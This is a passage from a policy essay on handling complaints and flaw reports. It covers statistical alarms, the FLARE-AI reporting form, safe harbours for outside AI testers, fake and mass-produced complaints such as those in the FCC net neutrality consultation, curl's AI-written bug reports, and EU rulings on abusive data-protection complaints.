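An alarm means that a group is probably sending in more reports than its size would suggest. This is a good reason to open an inquiry, but a regulator that fined a company based on the alarm alone would be punishing it for who had complained. The regulator first has to find out whether the harm is real, whether it is unequal and whether it breaks a rule.

The regulator could first check a random sample of the reports, then survey a random sample of users, including those who never complained, much as Crowe visited random farms instead of the ones campaigners had filmed. Suppose the survey finds that the system harmed 5% of people both inside and outside the group, but 40% of those harmed inside the group reported it, compared with 20% of those harmed outside. The difference in reporting would explain the alarm, and the regulator could close the case. If the survey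 instead found that the system harmed 10% of people inside the group and 5% outside, the regulator could demand the company's records and look for the cause.

Sometimes the inquiry will confirm the harm without finding anyone at fault. The link between Covid-19 vaccines and myocarditis was real, and knowing about it helped doctors and patients, but a side effect doesn't mean the manufacturer broke a rule. A system may also be unsafe even when there is no alarm, as the table's fourth group shows.

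### Reporting flaws that anyone can reproduce

Some faults can be confirmed without statistics. If a particular prompt makes a chatbot reveal other customers' data, one report that includes the prompt may be enough, because the company can try the prompt itself. The people who find such flaws are often researchers, and many of them don't know where to send a report.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most did not properly collect which version of a model the person had used or how they had accessed it. A company needs these details to reproduce the fault.

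A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. A responsible researcher might therefore want to tell a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

FLARE-AI is a single reporting form with six required questions and up to 30 in all. It produces a standard file that a researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. At its release in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. It also keeps no central store of reports, which hackers could raid for unfixed flaws, so someone else would have to pool the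 reports to look for patterns.

In July, Senator Warner proposed a bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Users' reports can point to a problem, but someone usually has to test the system to find the cause. If the regulator is slow and the company is unwilling, only outside researchers are left to do the testing, and they may break the company's rules by doing it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter them. To find out whether a bank's chatbot gives women worse advice, for example, a researcher might have to send it thousands of automated questions under invented names.

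Stanford HAI reports that none of the seven leading developers in an earlier study offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. The proposed remedy is a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith.

American law offers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). An AI system's flattery or racial bias, for example, is not a security hole in the usual sense.

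The US Copyright Office also declined to exempt AI research from a ban on getting around digital locks, partly because it thought the ban did not apply to common testing techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls this a partial win. Researchers who use those techniques could cite the Office's view if a company threatened to sue, but other techniques may still be illegal.

HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if someone else sues them. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. Both rules matter because a company is most likely to change its mind when a researcher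 has found something embarrassing.

But the scheme is voluntary, and a company's promise covers only AI systems it owns or controls, as Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes. Someone testing a bank's chatbot might therefore need one promise from the bank and another from the developer of the underlying model. Adopting the safe harbour also does not expand the list of products a company invites people to test.

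Companies have other ways to control outside testing. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of testers and can decide who gets which work. The testers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as Gujarat's auditors did with the factories that hired them. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they reveal a flaw, and says this is only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable while the company works on a fix, but researchers also need to be free to publish if the company never fixes the flaw.

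No company can protect a tester from criminal law, including the laws against sexual images of children. FLARE-AI asks about such images at the start and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting forms don't resolve difficult questions about researchers' liability.

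## False, mass-produced and retaliatory complaints

FLARE-AI's form can send one report to several organisations at once, so a false report would reach all of them too. Complaints schemes have always had to deal with obsessives and fraudsters, but a language model can now write, in seconds, a complaint that takes an official hours to read. Meanwhile, some companies have sued the people who report on them.

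### One household near an airport

In 2015, Reagan National Airport in Washington received 8,760 complaints about aircraft noise, and 6,852 of them came from two people at one address. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, calculated that the household complained almost 19 times a day. Other airports had similar complainants. At Denver's airport, only 42 households complained all year, and one person who lived 30 miles away filed 73% of the complaints.

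Dourado and Russell worry that a few callers have pushed American regulators towards noise standards that are too strict. They worked for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank. Their evidence on this point is thin, because standards did get stricter over the years, but possibly for other reasons.

The complaints need not have been false, since a plane may well have flown over the house, and over the neighbours' houses, each time somebody in the household called. But it would be a mistake to read 8,760 complaints as 8,760 annoyed people. An airport can prevent this by publishing the number of households next to the number of calls, which costs almost nothing and still lets everyone complain. The household's persistence may not have helped other residents. The president of a local campaign said he hoped that news of one person's calls would not distract from his group's argument,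 according to the Daily Herald's *Reagan airport says 1 person filed 6,500 noise complaints*.

### Millions of fake people

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Someone could flood a complaints portal in the same way, although these were comments on a proposed rule, not complaints.

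Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors copied the names and addresses of real people, in one case from a stolen database. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality.

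Checking that each name matched an address would have caught invented people but missed many of the industry's fakes, which used real people's names and addresses. Asking people whether they had sent the comments would have worked better. In a random sample of 100 comments, the FCC could have expected about 80 fakes. Many of the people contacted would not have replied, but the few dozen who did would have been enough to show that the total was worthless.

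Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, about what the whole campaign had cost. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

### Complaints for profit

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, concerned credit reports (Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026)). In 2019, about 150,000 complaints concerned credit reports.

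The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau blames the surge in credit reporting complaints on several overlapping causes, including credit repair firms and social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Credit repair firms charge people to remove bad entries from their credit records. The bureau forwards complaints for free, so a firm can use it to dispute every bad entry cheaply, including accurate ones.

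The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described its complaint system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" in a report quoted in WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026). The bureau's published totals do not show how many claims are fictitious. In 2025 it sent 90% of complaints to companies, referred 3% to other agencies and found 7% not actionable. Forwarding a complaint does not verify it, so the share of false complaints could be far above 7%. Staff could check a random sample of 400 complaints against the credit files to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

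The bureau has instead made complaining harder. It tells people to dispute an error with the credit reporting company first, and it lets companies return a complaint without a full answer if, for example, an unauthorised third party sent it, according to the CFPB. That is reasonable protection against credit repair firms. But the accused company makes the first judgement about who was authorised, and a woman who helps her elderly father to complain may look like an unauthorised third party. A campaigner quoted in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes steps to reduce the number* said the changes would "scare people away from making complaints". The bureau has also proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40% from the early 2025 level, so it is hard to tell whether it wants to reduce only false complaints.

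Businesses can also use complaints against each other. In 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competitors. If a search engine removes a page before checking the notice, the sender can hurt a rival even if the complaint is eventually rejected.

### When AI writes the complaint

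The best record of how AI affects reporting comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. The project used to pay people who found security flaws. In 2025 it received a flood of AI-written reports, many describing flaws that did not exist.

LWN describes several defences that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried against AI-generated reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the start of February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

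Then the reports got better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the surge in AI reports (Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*). More of the others identified ordinary bugs worth fixing. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. A ban on AI-written reports would therefore have rejected every real vulnerability among them.

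Ending the payments may have discouraged people who only wanted the money. But developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, so better AI models probably explain most of the improvement.

Accurate reports still take time to read. When 15% are real vulnerabilities, the team has to read six or seven reports to find one. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes a May post in which Stenberg said that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). The project then began to handle less serious flaws in public and limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Because this limit applies whether or not contributors use AI, it limits the demands on the team's time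 without anyone having to guess who wrote what.

Bodies that handle the public's complaints have less evidence about quality. The table compares curl with figures from Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*, Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026) and the European Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about EU institutions.

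| | Change in volume | Evidence about quality |
|---|---|---|
| curl | About double, spring 2026 against 2025 | Share of real vulnerabilities recovered to 15–16% |
| European Ombudsman | Up 54%, 2025 against 2024 | Inquiries rose by only 19% |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Up 23%, first quarter of 2026 against the same period of 2025 | Some AI-written complaints contain irrelevant or wrong information |
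| The Property Ombudsman (UK) | Up more than 50%, first half of 2026 against the same period of 2024 | More detailed submissions |

AI did not cause all of these increases. The Property Ombudsman also cites a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of those rights. The European Ombudsman attributes part of its rise to chatbots that suggest the office to people looking for help, so some of those people may have written their complaints themselves.

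The additional European complaints may have been weaker. The office received 1,226 more complaints than in the previous year but opened only 77 more inquiries, or one for every 16 extra complaints. In 2024 it had opened about one for every five or six complaints. Chatbots may be sending people there with problems outside its remit. But the staff may also have been unable to take on many more inquiries, however good the complaints were.

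Complaint handlers object more consistently to the length of submissions. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Reading one would take nearly seven hours at two minutes a page. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). South Africa's financial ombudsman says AI-written complaints often cite plausible but wrong or invented information (Wagiet (2026), in *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*).

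A bank may have treated a customer unfairly even if the complaint cites an invented law. To tell whether the quality of complaints has fallen, an ombudsman would need to compare the share it upholds before and after people started using AI, as curl in effect did. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* reports a recent upsurge in cases, based on monthly figures obtained from a dozen British complaints bodies, but notes that there is little direct research on AI's part in it.

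AI also helps people who would otherwise have stayed silent. *AI in complaints* (2026), Ombudsman Western Australia's guide for public agencies, says AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words and make it clearer. Many of the missing complaints about New York's hiring software might have come from such people.

People still start most of these complaints themselves. An AI agent could search for possible breaches itself and file a complaint about each. Researchers at several organisations, including GovAI, call the flooding of public bodies with AI-made requests "agentic flooding", according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the British newspaper. The Labour Party, one of the organisations affected, said half the emails it receives involve AI.

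### How many complaints are too many?

EU privacy law lets a regulator refuse complaints that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a reasonable fee for them. In 2020 Austria's data protection authority used this power against a man known in court papers as F R. He had complained that a company had not answered his request for his personal data within a month. Over about 20 months he had filed 77 similar complaints against different companies, and he regularly phoned the authority to add to them. The authority had been limiting people to two complaints a month, according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), and F R had averaged nearly four.

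The EU's highest court ruled in January 2025 that a regulator cannot refuse a person's complaints because of their number alone (CJEU's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025)). Someone whom 77 companies have ignored may have good reason to complain about each one, and a fixed limit would protect the companies he complained about last. The regulator must therefore show that the person had an abusive intention. It might do so if he targeted many companies with no connection to him and seemed to want to paralyse the regulator.

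The Court also held that a regulator cannot refuse complaints because one person takes up too much staff time, since governments must give it enough resources to handle the complaints it receives. Once the regulator has proved abuse, it can either charge a fee or refuse the complaints, but it must give reasons. The Court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether F R had acted abusively.

This is a good rule for one persistent man, but it will be harder to apply when people use AI agents. Someone who tells an agent to request data from 5,000 companies and complain about every late reply may sincerely want all of them to obey the law. The regulator would then have to argue that the person did not need those complaints to protect his own rights.

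Three weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court listed signs of abusive intention and said that malice was not required. Some of the signs are sensible, such as a wish to flood the authority. But CEE Legal Matters' *Abuse of Data Protection Rights* reports that the list also includes complaining for publicity or out of hostility, and causing a company to process one's data solely to assert one's rights. A researcher who applies for a job to find out what a hiring tool records might fit that last description, and campaign groups routinely seek publicity. Another Austrian court has since held that a complaint may be abusive if handling it would burden the authority unreasonably, which is hard to reconcile with the EU Court's view of resources.

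The EU Court has also considered people who request their personal data to make money. An Austrian man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data just under two weeks later, and sought at least €1,000 in compensation when the optician refused. The company cited published reports that he did this routinely. In March 2026 the Court held that a company may refuse even a person's first request if it can prove that the person made it to engineer a claim for compensation, according to DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026). A German court still has to decide whether this man's request was made for that purpose.

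### What each defence costs

Every way of blocking bad complaints also blocks some good ones.

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Invented people | Stolen names | People without documents, or with reason to fear exposure |
| Fee or deposit | Cheap mass filing | Campaigns with money | People without money |
| Merging duplicates | One person counted many times | Copies that AI has reworded | Someone with several separate problems |
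| Evidence requirement | Vague accusations | Forged documents | People who cannot see how a system works |
| Checks on a random sample | Large-scale fabrication | Isolated lies | Almost nobody |
| Penalty for knowing falsehood | Lies by people the authority can trace | Anonymous liars | Honest people afraid of being disbelieved |
| Suspension of repeat abusers | Persistent offenders | New accounts | Frequent reporters who make some mistakes |

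A filing fee could deter genuine complaints as well as mass-produced ones. If the FCC had charged $1 for each comment, Broadband for America's campaign would have cost about $12.7 million instead of $4.2 million, which might have stopped it. But roughly four million genuine commenters would also have had to pay, and many would not have bothered. A deposit that the authority keeps only when a complaint is plainly abusive would be fairer. Still, people who can't spare the money for a month might not complain, and the authority would decide who gets a refund.

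Merging duplicates needs care because identical wording does not prove fraud. Campaign groups often give supporters a standard letter, and 5,000 people who sign it may all mean it. Their letters should count as one argument made by 5,000 people. Checking for identical wording can also miss fraud, because a language model can write a different letter for each of 5,000 invented people.

Requiring complainants to submit evidence works well when a phone can record the whole breach, as New York requires for its paid reports of idling vehicles. But a rejected job applicant cannot provide a copy of the software that rejected her. In cases like hers, an authority could ask for details that an honest complainant would have, such as the date, the employer and the rejection email, and gather the technical evidence itself.

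A penalty should require proof that the person who made the claim knew it was false. A rule penalizing any false statement could have punished Animal Rising for the farms it misidentified, even though its footage also led inspectors to real breaches.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently send them manifestly unfounded notices about illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the number and share of a person's notices that were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. So someone with 20 bad notices out of 500 should be treated more leniently than someone with 20 out of 20. This test is better than Austria's limit of two a month. But the platform applies it to people who are often complaining about the platform's own failures, and curl's experience suggests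 that the worst offenders will open new accounts.

Random checks do best in the table because they happen after people have complained. They require staff, but a few hundred checks can show whether millions of submissions are trustworthy. An authority can also accept complaints from anyone but be stricter about which ones it counts. A tip about a dangerous product may deserve a look whoever sent it, but if five false reports in a row can set off a statistical alarm, that alarm should use only reports from people the authority has verified.

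### When the accused sues

In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech on the platform. X said the group had broken the platform's rules by scraping posts, and that its research had driven advertisers away. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars. It did not sue for defamation, a claim that would have drawn it into an argument about whether the research was true.

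A federal judge in California dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. He relied partly on a California law that allows early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at protected speech. X appealed.

The Center still published its estimate of Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. But it had spent eight months defending itself before the judge ruled, and a doctoral student or a small charity threatened with a similar lawsuit might have deleted the data. A company can therefore benefit from suing even if it expects to lose. Some places reduce that advantage with laws that allow early dismissal and make the company pay the defendant's legal costs.

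Fear of retaliation is the best argument for anonymity. An employee of an AI company might lose her career for making a true complaint, but anonymity also protects a rival who makes a false one. Authorities can reduce this problem by learning the complainant's name but keeping it from the accused. They can then ask the complainant questions and notice when 50 complaints come from one person. This works only if people trust the authority to keep their names secret, and a leak or a court order could still expose them.

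Some people will report only if they can stay anonymous. The AI Office's whistleblower inbox allows this, and an authority can accept such reports as leads without treating them as proof. Knowing who sent a report matters less when others can check the evidence. Anyone could check Delve's leaked audit reports, whoever had posted them, but an anonymous account of a private conversation can't be checked that way. Some complaints cannot be anonymous. For example, a bank can't correct a customer's account without knowing whose it is.

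### What the accused is owed before publication

In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' descriptions of what happened to them because the descriptions were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Consumer advocates warned that this would make patterns of misconduct harder for the public to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

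A journalist or a state prosecutor would need to notice that 200 customers describe the same trick in their own words, and a count of complaints cannot show that. The descriptions are one-sided, and some are presumably false, so the bureau could publish each one with the company's reply beside it and a clear statement that nobody has verified either.

Complaint counts can also be unfair. A bank with 10 million customers and 2,000 complaints looks worse than one with 100,000 customers and 100 complaints, although its customers complain only a fifth as often. Any published ranking should therefore adjust for the number of customers and exclude complaints the authority has found to be fabricated.

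The accused should normally get a chance to answer before an authority publishes an allegation, but not always before it investigates. Advance notice can spoil a surprise inspection, as it would have at the Australian abattoir. An authority that suspects a company might destroy records should secure them before notifying the company. If people are in immediate danger, the authority may have to issue a public warning before the company has replied, and correct that warning just as prominently if the allegation turns out to be wrong.

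Individuals need more protection from false complaints than companies do. A large developer can publish a rebuttal and survive a month of bad headlines, but an engineer named in a false complaint may never get the complaint removed from search results. Investigators usually need the names of the people involved, but the public can understand most allegations about a product without them.
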